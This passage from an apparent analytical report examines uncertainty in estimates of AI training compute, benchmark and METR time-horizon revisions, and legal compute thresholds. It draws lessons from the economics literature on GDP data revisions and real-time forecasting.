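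Epoch AI prefers the first formula because the second usually requires a guess about utilization. But estimates from the first formula can still be unreliable if the inputs are poor. The table lists ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on 500 billion parameters and 8.35 trillion tokens. The token count is based on a report that ByteDance had 500 terabytes of data and used about a tenth of it. The table labels the entry speculative, but Epoch AI labeled the same number high-precision in a mid-2025 list.

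OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training hardware. Leaked data suggest that it was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so at 33% utilization the training run would have taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is also the central estimate in *Compute-intensive models*, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

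The number format used in training adds further uncertainty, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI estimates from xAI's often vague statements that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At 16-bit speed and normal utilization, that gives 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's published total is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require 57 percent utilization or some 8-bit arithmetic. That total is still close to the range by the standards of such estimates.

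### What counts as training

Even a developer with complete records has to decide which computation to include. Epoch AI counts the final training run and leaves out the experiments that led up to it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

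The boundary mattered less until recently because most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training (learning to predict text) as for everything afterwards. Developers have since expanded reinforcement learning and other post-training, and the first formula misses this compute if it includes only the pre-training tokens. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that this later training added between 1 and 30 percent to the original model's compute.

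If a small model is trained on synthetic data from a large one, it is similarly unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Two analysts could therefore publish different totals for the same model without either making a mistake.

### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off how much compute would normally produce the model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks.

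Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and then estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method overstates a closed model's compute if the developer trained it more efficiently than the models used to fit the curves. To limit this, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

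Using compute estimates inferred from test scores to study how capability depends on compute is circular. Suppose a developer finds a better training recipe and reaches 80 percent on a test with 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when older recipes needed 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for the new model is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because older models needed that much to reach the same score. A plot of scores against estimated compute then puts the new model on the old curve, which hides the improvement. The plot also shows less scatter than it would with the true compute figures.

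Epoch AI tells users to exclude these figures from such analyses and labels them so users can filter them out. Excluding them removes many of the models a forecaster most wants, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose compute Epoch AI had estimated from benchmark scores.

### Confidence grades

Epoch AI grades its records as Confident, Likely or Speculative. Its *Data on AI Models* describes these as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, respectively, in either direction. Since June 2024 the grades have represented 90% intervals, according to its *Changelog*, so about one Confident figure in ten should be off by more than a factor of 3.

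Each grade covers a model's compute, parameter count and training data size, and reflects the least certain of the values listed. A model with well-documented compute can get a poor grade because its data size is a guess.

Because compute grows so fast, these factors are easier to judge as time. If compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor k equals this many months of growth:

months = 12 × ln k / ln 5

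An error of a factor of 3 in a compute estimate is equivalent to about 8 months of growth, a factor of 10 to 17 months, and a factor of 30 to 25 months. A forecaster who extrapolates from a single Speculative figure could be two years early or late even with the correct growth rate.

### Estimates that changed

The table compares estimates from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list with those in a later Epoch AI table, whose entries run to September 2025.

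| Model | Earlier estimate (FLOP) | Later estimate (FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 times higher |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 24% lower |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 25% lower |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | none | withdrawn |

The revision to GPT-4.5's compute estimate equals about nine months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. Epoch AI's later table does not explain the change, but the earlier figure apparently came from benchmark scores. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI also used evidence that included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, to estimate that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilization, those ranges imply 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The later estimate falls within that range, and the earlier one is half its lower end.

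The 24 percent revision to the Grok 3 estimate seems to come mainly from the number of chips. *Compute-intensive models* assumed 100,000 H100s, while the later table lists 80,000. The paper graded its estimate Confident, and the revision is well within what that grade allows.

The changelog does not record such revisions to individual models' figures. Its three entries, from June 2024 to July 2025, describe only changes to the documentation and the way the data are displayed. Anyone who wants to know what a forecaster could have seen on a given date needs a saved copy of the database from that date. Costa, for example, froze his compute figures on August 12, 2026.

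### Growth trends

Errors in compute estimates that would ruin a forecast based on one model affect a long trend much less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. An undated Epoch AI summary gives the same rate, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

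That narrow interval is reasonable even for such rough data if the errors are independent. Suppose a trend covers 50 models spread evenly over six years, and every estimate has the error of a Likely grade. The error in each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, but the slope's standard error is only 0.05 a year. If that were the only source of uncertainty, a measured growth rate of 5 times a year would have a 90% interval of about 4.1 to 6.0.

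The calculation fails if the errors change over time. If outsiders overstate the compute of recent models because those models were trained more efficiently, the estimated growth rate will be too high. An overstatement that grew steadily from none to a factor of 3 over six years would make true growth of 4.2 times a year look like 5 times a year.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* used a growth trend to predict that the largest models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 or 2025. Grok 3 did so in February 2025. The estimate of Grok 3's training compute was later cut to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the prediction still holds because that is 3.5 times the threshold.

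An older growth estimate held up less well. OpenAI reported in 2018 that compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives growth of 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010, or a doubling time of just under six months. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the second by about 1,600.

Revised data are one possible explanation for the difference. OpenAI's trend ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, a period in which training compute grew about 300,000-fold. Epoch AI once estimated AlphaGo Zero's training compute at more than 10²³ FLOP, but its later table gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, at least 150 times less. A change this large may reflect a new decision about what to count, such as whether to include the games the program played against itself.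 With the later figures, the doubling time between the two models is 5.8 months.

But the same table puts Google's translation system GNMT at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016. Compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to GNMT, almost exactly OpenAI's rate, but every 7.9 months from GNMT to GPT-3 in May 2020. OpenAI had measured an unusually fast period, and a forecaster could not have told from better estimates of each model's compute that it was about to end.

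### Relating capability to compute

Forecasts that plot capability against compute are much more sensitive to these errors, because random error in the compute estimates flattens the fitted line. The table shows how much of the true slope remains when all the estimates have the same grade, assuming that the errors are unrelated to the true values. Its two columns are for different spreads in the true values, given as standard deviations of the base-10 logarithm of compute.

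| Grade | Slope remaining, spread of 1 | Slope remaining, spread of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 92% | 75% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 73% | 40% |
| Speculative (factor of 30) | 55% | 24% |

These figures come from dividing the base-10 logarithm of the factor by 1.645, which converts a 90% interval into a standard deviation. For a factor of 10, the standard deviation is 0.61. If the models have a spread of 1, meaning that about two thirds of them are within a factor of 10 of the middle, the share of the slope that remains is 1/(1 + 0.61²), or 73 percent. Frontier models alone cover a narrower range, so the same errors flatten the line more for a forecaster who looks only at them. Estimates that make full use of the available evidence would flatten the line less, for the reasons given earlier, but a database that mixes leaks, benchmark scores and official figures is unlikely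 to meet that standard throughout.

Missing figures are a harder problem. Only seven systems in Costa's audit had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Costa found time horizons for 26 systems, all of them closed, but compute estimates for only 8 of the 27 closed systems. Adding more open-weight models to the compute data would not increase the number of systems with both figures unless someone also measured those models' time horizons.

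Whether a compute figure exists for a model depends on who built it, when, and whether they released it openly. These factors may also affect how much capability the developer got from its compute, so an estimate based on the seven systems may be biased as well as imprecise. Costa notes that the seven systems are also clustered in time. A line through them can look smooth even if it is unclear whether compute, better algorithms or better data caused the improvement.

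GPT-5 shows how missing compute figures can mislead a forecaster. According to Epoch AI, it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, while probably using less training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. A later Epoch AI table has no compute figure for GPT-5, so a line fitted to the models with figures leaves out one of the clearest examples of this change. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a forecaster who used that line and waited for a run ten times larger would be 17 months late.

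Repeating the analysis with low and high values for each model whose compute is undisclosed shows whether the conclusion changes. This is safer than filling the gaps with typical values from open-weight models, which would assume that closed developers use compute equally well when that is the question in doubt.

### Counting models above a legal threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US export-control rule issued in January 2025 used a threshold of 10²⁶. Forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold are more sensitive to errors in individual estimates than forecasts of growth are, because a small error can move a model from one side to the other.

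Developers can estimate their own models' total training compute fairly accurately. Under the EU Act's preamble, that total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let a developer choose its own estimation method, provided it judges the result accurate to within 30 percent. Outsiders rarely come close to that accuracy. If their errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a model they estimate at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold, has about an 85 percent chance of exceeding the threshold when the estimate is graded Confident, 69 percent when it is graded Likely and 63 percent when it is graded Speculative.

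In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below but could not confidently rule out. Some of the 33 were also doubtful. Inflection-2.5 was listed at exactly 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the later table's estimate is 8.0 × 10²⁴, which is 20 percent lower and below the threshold.

Revising one estimate can also undermine others that were based on it. Epoch AI had no compute data for the video generators Sora and Veo 2, so it compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which it believed had used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Both seemed better than Movie Gen, and their developers had more compute, so Epoch AI judged that they were above the threshold. Its later table lists Movie Gen's video model at only 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that is the right figure for the comparison, a model could have used several times as much compute as Movie Gen and still be below the threshold.

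Revisions can also leave the count unchanged. The two models with estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP in the mid-2025 list were Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, while the later table lists two from the same period, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5.

Errors don't necessarily cancel across many models either, because smaller models usually outnumber larger ones. Suppose 30 models really used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 100 used 5 × 10²⁴, and all the estimates contain independent errors of the Likely grade. About 9 of the larger models would appear below 10²⁵ and about 31 of the smaller ones would appear above it, so an analyst would count 52 models above 10²⁵ instead of 30.

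Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted such counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projected the size of the largest run and the number of new models each year, then drew models from the historical distribution of sizes. The table shows their forecasts for the total number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

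| Date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| End of 2029 | – | 235 |

Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models will exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

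The two forecasts agree fairly well for the first two years, but both rely on Epoch AI's database and so share its errors. Kumar and Manning's method also depends heavily on the size of the largest run each year. For 2024, they took the largest run to be GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure Epoch AI had inferred from benchmark scores.

Even the forecasts for 2025 are hard to check. Epoch AI's later table, which ends in September, lists three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the year. The table gives no figure for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The forecasts may have been too high, or these models may have crossed the threshold without outsiders being able to tell.

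Missing compute figures also affect forecasting methods. Epoch AI's data for 2023 included 70 notable new models, but only 44 had compute estimates. Extrapolating from the full series gives 88 notable models for 2025 and 155 for 2030, while extrapolating from only those with compute estimates gives 61 and 140. Assumptions about growth make a far larger difference by 2030, with 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. Errors in individual estimates therefore matter most for counts over the next year or two, when many models are close to the threshold.

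Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this threshold from 2025 to 2028. Regulators would avoid a rapidly growing list, but an error in estimating the largest run's compute would shift the threshold for every other model.

### Chips and data centers as a check

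Hardware evidence can rule out a training run of a given size, even when the developer discloses nothing. Transformer reported an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of the year. Scaling up GPT-4's pre-training by a factor of 100 would have taken about 800,000 H100s running for months, so OpenAI could not have done it in that time.

Data center capacity also sets an upper limit on training compute. The largest known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had an estimated capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the whole site trained one model for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The same calculation gives about 3.6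 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that site, so a run as large as Grok 4's would need more than 100 days, higher utilization or a second site.

These comparisons depend on the accuracy of the estimates behind them. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expressed how much training a data center could do in a month as a multiple of GPT-4's training compute. Replacing the central estimate for GPT-4 with the ends of its 90% interval would change 20 runs to anywhere from about 10 to 51, with no change in the data center's capacity.

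Chip shipments show how much computing power is being added worldwide, but not how its owners use it. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, which is more than Colossus 2 has. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so total shipments set only a very loose upper limit on the compute used in any one training run.

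Chip sales figures are more useful for checking whether a growth trend can last. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute is growing fivefold. Unless training runs keep getting longer, the share of the world's chips used by the largest runs must roughly double every year. If the largest run used 1 percent of the chips today, the largest run would need all of them in less than seven years, so either training compute must grow more slowly before then or chip production must grow faster.

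When a company discloses no compute figures, its spending gives a rough ceiling on its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, the typical price Epoch AI used for 2024, that would buy 5 billion chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, so the ceiling is probably higher, but the money also pays for experiments and for serving customers. If a tenth of the money went into one training run, that run would still use more compute than Grok 4's.

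## What the revision record of economic statistics teaches, and where AI differs

AI forecasters have only a few years of revised figures, whereas economists have successive versions of the main US statistics going back to 1965. The economic record is long enough to test whether revisions follow a pattern and whether a forecaster can exploit it.

### Why agencies publish early and revise later

Measuring a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces, takes years, but central banks and businesses want a figure within weeks. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) therefore publishes an estimate about a month after each quarter ends and revises it in each of the next two months. According to Clements and Galvão, the BEA extrapolates about 25 percent of the components in the first estimate from past trends, and 13 percent in the third. It revises the figure again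 in each of the next three summers, when it has annual surveys and business tax returns.

About every five years the BEA also makes a benchmarking revision (unrelated to AI benchmarks). It realigns the whole series with sources that are too expensive to collect more often, such as the census of manufacturing, and often changes definitions and methods at the same time. A new definition changes past figures without correcting an error. If the BEA started counting the work of homemakers, to use an example from Mankiw and Shapiro, its figures for past output would rise.

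A revision can be much larger than past revisions would suggest. In January 2009 the BEA estimated that US output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. A month later it changed this to 6.2 percent. *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (Croushore 2009) describes this as the largest first revision on record. Past revisions had lowered growth in recessions by only 0.08 percentage points on average.

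Revisions can also come very late. The BEA first reported that consumer spending grew 0.8 percent in the second quarter of 1973. By 1982 it had cut the figure to −1.3 percent, and in December 2003 it was still revising it, this time to −0.2 percent. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of US productivity growth also had many striking revisions a decade or more after the period they covered.

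Even growth rates averaged over several years can be revised substantially. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) compares five-year growth rates in successive versions of the data. The 1995 version showed US business investment growing 5.7 percent a year between late 1989 and late 1994, and the 1999 version showed 2.7 percent for the same period. The main reason was that the BEA had stopped valuing output at the prices of one fixed year and begun updating the prices continually, which especially affected computers. The estimate of total output growth changed much less, from 2.3 to 1.9 percent a year.

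### Testing whether revisions are predictable

To tell news from noise, economists collect the first and final figures for many quarters and fit a line:

revision = α + β × first figure + error

If the revisions are news, nobody could have predicted them from the first figure, so α and β should both be zero. If they are noise, β should be negative, because high first figures tend to come down. In the earlier example of test scores, where the final scores had a variance of 64 and the errors a variance of 36, β would be −36/100, or −0.36, and α would be 18. For a first score of 70, the predicted revision is 18 − 0.36 × 70, or about −7 points, the same result as with shrinkage.

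Economists also regress the revision on the final figure. The slope should be zero if the revisions remove noise and positive if they add news. If both slopes clearly differ from zero, the revisions are a mixture of the two. If neither does, there are too few data to tell.

Mankiw and Shapiro ran these tests on US gross national product from 1976 to 1982. Revisions to real growth between the estimate made 15 days after the quarter and the final figure had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points at an annual rate. A first estimate of zero growth therefore left an 80 percent range of −2.8 to +2.8 percent for the final figure, which could mean a recession or a healthy expansion. They could not predict the direction of the revision from the first figure, interest rates or stock returns. The standard deviation of growth rates increased from 4.0 points in the 15-day estimates to 4.6 in the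 final ones, as expected when revisions are news.

A first figure can be very inaccurate and still be the best guess available. Mankiw and Shapiro thought the first estimates might have been the best guess because BEA staff met to evaluate and adjust them before release. But with only 28 quarters of data, their tests could easily have missed a modest pattern in the revisions.

In *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements*, Faust, Rogers and Wright (2000) applied the same regression to seven large economies. Their data began in 1965 for the United States, Britain and Canada, and later for the others, and ended in 1997. They also tested whether a forecaster could have used the pattern at the time. For each quarter, they refitted the regression using only earlier data, predicted the revision and added it to that quarter's first figure. The last column of the table shows how much this changed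 the mean squared error of the first figures.

| Country | Slope β | Share of variance in revisions explained | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | −0.64 | 62% | −31% |
| United Kingdom | −0.52 | 52% | −52% |
| Japan | −0.41 | 42% | −35% |
| Germany | −0.48 | 40% | −37% |
| Canada | −0.39 | 27% | −27% |
| France | −0.24 | 7% | too few data |
| United States | −0.10 | 2% | +7% |

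For example, the first British estimate for the first quarter of 1971 was −4.7 percent. With the British α of 0.44, the predicted revision is 0.44 + 0.52 × 4.7, or 2.9 points, which gives a corrected estimate of −1.8 percent. The later official figure was −1.2 percent. Faust and colleagues included this quarter in the fit, so this is an illustration, not a true forecast. In the United States, however, the correction made the first figures slightly less accurate.

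The improvements were statistically significant only for Japan and Britain. The calculation also assumed that final figures arrive within a year, which makes the correction look somewhat easier than it would have been.

Publishing early doesn't explain the differences between countries. In the late 1990s Britain published its first figure an average of 26 days after the quarter ended, and the United States took 30. How an agency makes the figure seems to matter more. Britain's statisticians got production data before spending and income data, and they more or less published the production figure as it stood. Revisions to such a figure are predictable even if all three sources are unbiased, because nobody has shrunk it to allow for its error.

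In Croushore's example of the alternative, an agency's incomplete sample suggests growth of 1.2 percent, employment and recent productivity together suggest 2.5 percent, and income data suggest 0.8 percent. If past experience shows that the three deserve equal weight, the agency publishes their average, 1.5 percent, and later revisions should reflect only new information.

Japanese statisticians also later cut the last growth figure published before a national election by about 0.3 percentage points more than other figures, or over a point at an annual rate. Political manipulation may explain this. Businesses may also postpone investment until after an election, with the first estimate missing the delay, and the pattern did appear mostly in investment. The Japanese result was only marginally significant, and Faust and colleagues found no such effect in the United States, Britain or Canada.

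Aruoba (2008), in *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved*, found that first announcements of the major US economic variables were biased. He also found that revisions were large compared with the variables themselves and predictable from information available at the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Data Revisions Are Not Well Behaved* (2005), also presents evidence that professional forecasters ignored this predictability.

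This conflicts less with Mankiw and Shapiro than it seems to. Aruoba looked at many variables, and their revisions behave differently. Clements and Galvão describe tests of 25 US series, in which revisions looked like news for 9, like noise for 7, and like neither clearly for the other 9. Croushore adds that an apparent bias may come from later changes of definition, which nobody could have predicted. A pattern can also be real but too weak to use, as the US row of the table suggests.

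Revisions that cannot be predicted from the first figure may still be predictable from other data. Clements and Galvão (2015), in *Predicting Early Data Revisions to US GDP*, found that models using monthly indicators and daily stock returns predicted the change between the second and third US GDP estimates better than surveys of forecasters did.

A useful pattern in revisions can also disappear. According to Croushore, revisions to US industrial production were predictable until the Federal Reserve, which compiles the figures, changed its procedures. Anyone who kept applying the old correction would have added an error to the new figures.

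### Forecasting with data that will change

In October 1992, Federal Reserve officials worried that the US economy was slipping back into recession. The figures they had were much weaker than today's data, which show growth of 3.3 percent that year. To make such comparisons possible, Croushore and Stark built a public collection of vintages, which record the data as they stood in the middle of every quarter since November 1965. The table shows a small part of the GDP data, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars, as Clements and Galvão reproduce it.

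| Quarter measured | November 2013 vintage | February 2014 vintage | August 2014 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, second quarter | 15,679.7 | 15,679.7 | 15,606.6 |
| 2013, third quarter | 15,790.1 | 15,839.3 | 15,779.9 |
| 2013, fourth quarter | – | 15,965.6 | 15,916.2 |

Each column shows the data a forecaster would have downloaded on that date, and each row shows the successive estimates of one figure. The BEA eventually revised third-quarter output to slightly below its first estimate. Its estimate of growth in that quarter still rose from 0.70 percent to 1.11 percent, because it had cut second-quarter output by more.

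A growth rate is meaningful only if both figures come from the same published version of the data. In the summer of 2013, a benchmarking revision raised recorded output for the last quarter of 2012 from 13,665 to 15,540, mostly because the BEA had begun measuring output in the prices of a later year. Dividing the new figure for early 2013 by the old one for late 2012 would have given growth of 14 percent in three months, when the correct figure was 0.3 percent.

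The same mistake is easy to make with AI and harder to notice. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes on METR's old tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Comparing the two gives 1.2 doublings of progress. But GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on the new tasks, so progress measured on the same tasks was 0.6 doublings.

Croushore and Stark's forecasts were about equally accurate with the data available at the time of each forecast and with the fully revised data of 1999. Their forecasts, which started in 1965, predicted output growth over the next year from its last four quarterly values. The root-mean-square error was 2.38 percentage points with the data available at the time and 2.40 with the revised data, though the two errors differed by about 0.2 points in some five-year periods.

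The greater benefit of vintages is exposing methods that only seem to work. Croushore's main example is an index of leading indicators that predicted past US recessions well in revised data but had a very poor record in real time. The two records differed because the index's makers had changed it after it failed, and because early releases of its components differed from later ones.

#### Choosing a target

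Croushore and Stark's results depended more on which published figures they treated as final than on which data they used to make the forecasts. Their real-time forecasts had a typical error of 2.38 points when judged against the 1999 figures, 2.67 against the figures published a year after the forecast period, and 2.80 against the last figures published before the next benchmark revision.

Croushore recommends judging forecasts against an early release or the last vintage before a benchmarking revision. In 2008, for example, the BEA was considering counting research and development as investment from 2013, which would probably raise GDP. He argues, sensibly, that forecasters should not have adjusted for that possible change.

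#### Fitting a model to early figures

Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting*, got a larger gain by changing the data used to fit a model. They predicted GDP growth in the current quarter from monthly changes in employment, industrial production and retail sales. Most forecasters fit such a model to the latest vintage of all the data. Koenig and colleagues instead used, for each past quarter, only the monthly data a forecaster would have had then, with the first release of GDP as the outcome.

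The table shows the typical error of each method over 32 quarters from 1990 to 1997, judged against GDP figures from January 1999.

| Method | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Latest vintage of monthly data and GDP | 1.71 |
| Original monthly data, latest vintage of GDP | 1.62 |
| Original monthly data, first release of GDP | 1.40 |
| Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts | 1.48 |

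Most of the improvement came from using the first release of GDP as the outcome, even though the aim was to predict the revised figure. If the revisions are news, meaning nobody could have predicted them, they are unrelated to the monthly data, and including them in the outcome only adds scatter. Extra scatter does the most harm when there are few observations. In a simplified version of the model, Koenig and colleagues calculated that removing it should cut the variance of the forecast error by 6.5 percent with 20 observations and by 0.7 percent with 200.

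First releases of GDP were also much easier to predict. The same method's typical error for them was only 0.78 points.

#### Modeling the revisions themselves

A more ambitious approach is to estimate how the agency's errors behave and remove them. Philip Howrey proposed a model in 1978 in which errors persist:

error in this first figure = h × error in the last first figure + new error

If the last figure was 1 point too high and h is 0.4, the forecaster subtracts 0.4 points from the new figure and then weighs the result against the model's own prediction. Jan Jacobs and Simon van Norden later allowed for both kinds of revision at once:

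published figure = true value − news still to come + noise

Each release has its own amounts of news and noise, and a program estimates them from the history of revisions.

Methods that model data revisions have had mixed results. *Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (2018) applies the news-and-noise idea to several releases of US output, measured from both spending and incomes. The resulting series fits the data better than an existing combined measure, and the extra releases were particularly useful in the quarters before the 2008 recession. But Howrey found little improvement when he applied his own method to business inventories. Clements and Galvão report that an elaborate revision model was no better than Koenig's simpler method at forecasting US growth and inflation. In simulations, the simpler methods performed better even on data generated by the elaborate model, unless the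 sample was fairly large.

Such models have many coefficients to estimate. One version, which tracks 14 successive estimates of each quarter, has 210, with 15 in each of its 14 equations. Benchmarking revisions are too irregular to include in the models, and a change of method can invalidate them completely.

### How AI revisions differ

| | Economic statistics | AI measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target fixed? | Mostly, and agencies apply new definitions to past years too | Evaluators change the tasks as models improve and leave many old models on the old tasks |
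| When do revisions come? | Mostly on a published schedule | When someone finds a mistake, adds tasks or discloses a figure |
| Which way do they run? | Close to zero on average, with extreme first figures moving back toward normal in some countries | Up or down, depending on the cause |
| Can the measured party influence the figure? | Seldom, though a government may want good news | Yes, through training data, launch settings and disclosure |
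| Can anyone measure the subject again? | No, but new records of the same quarter keep arriving | Yes, until the developer withdraws the model |
| Do old vintages survive? | Public archives reach back to 1965 for the main US series | Some do, but coverage is patchy |

Statistical agencies revise GDP on a schedule, so after three annual revisions a figure has been checked against better data three times. An AI score may go unrevised for a year only because nobody has checked it. For example, FrontierMath's high error rate became known only when Epoch AI audited the whole set.

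Economists' standard adjustment can also be wrong for AI. All seven slopes in the table of countries are negative, so the usual advice is to move extreme figures toward the average. Faulty test questions have the opposite effect. If a share q of the questions is faulty and models get no credit for them, the first score is (1 − q) times the final one, and:

revision = [q/(1 − q)] × first score

For FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, where q was about 0.43, this gives a slope of +0.75, so shrinking a high score toward the average would have moved it away from its final value. It would still make sense to shrink scores somewhat to account for random error, but only after correcting for the faulty questions.

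When METR switched to new tasks, its revisions also had a positive slope against the first figures. Costa's line relating new horizons to old ones had a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale. Subtracting the old horizon from both sides gives a slope of +0.206 for the revision against the first figure, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.390. The interval excludes zero, so METR's revisions were predictable by the usual test. But the test doesn't show whether METR removed an error or changed the scale. Mankiw and Shapiro avoided this problem by using a special BEA series with constant definitions. METR's closest equivalent is its run of five models on the old tasks with new software.

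These tests cannot detect contamination, because they take the later figure as the true value. Rerunning a contaminated model gives the same inflated score, so the revision is zero. If this happened with every model on a benchmark, both α and β would be zero and the launch scores would look perfectly efficient. A small revision is therefore good evidence that random error is small, but it is no evidence about contamination.

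Past corrections are also less reliable for AI because developers have a stake in the results. A business that fills in a government survey has little reason to care how its answers affect GDP, but an AI developer has a commercial interest in a high score. It can train on similar problems or use a lot of compute for the launch results. Those choices may change once customers start following a test, so an error estimated from last year's models may not apply to this year's.

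AI evaluators have one advantage over economists in that they can measure some of their errors without a long revision record. The BEA can't rerun a past quarter, so economists have to infer the size of its errors from decades of revisions. An evaluator with money and access to a model can run it ten times in a week to measure the random variation between runs, and test it on new tasks of the same kind to see how much the choice of tasks matters.

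### Which methods carry over

Archiving vintages is the easiest method to copy. Croushore and Stark had been collecting data for eight years when they described their dataset. Much of the work was establishing when each old figure had become available, because publications often omitted the date. AI evaluators could avoid this work by saving a dated copy of their results before each change, along with the task version, the software, the computing budget and the result for each question. Forecasters who depend on someone else's database can save their own copies, as Costa did with his compute figures.

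Forecasters can also easily name the release they are predicting. A forecast of "the best time horizon at the end of 2027" doesn't specify which tasks, correction or publication date count. If it instead predicts the first horizon that METR publishes for a given model, on a named version of its tasks, it can be scored even if METR later revises the figure. It should also specify how it will be scored if METR publishes no figure or calls the figure unreliable. Such a forecast is easier to judge but narrower, since a first release includes whatever errors the evaluator has not yet found. Estimating the model's real ability requires a separate estimate of those errors.

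Koenig and colleagues' method carries over to AI only in part. A forecaster who will feed launch scores into a model should also fit it to launch scores, for the same reason that economists should fit a model to the kind of data they will feed it. Koenig and colleagues expected the largest gains in small samples, and AI samples are small. However, using first releases as the outcome works because revisions to US GDP are mostly news, meaning they could not be predicted when the first release came out. When a test has faulty questions, revisions to its launch scores are partly predictable, so a forecaster should correct the known faults before fitting a model. Launch scores are also not comparable if they were produced under different conditions, as OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results for o3 were, even if both are first releases.

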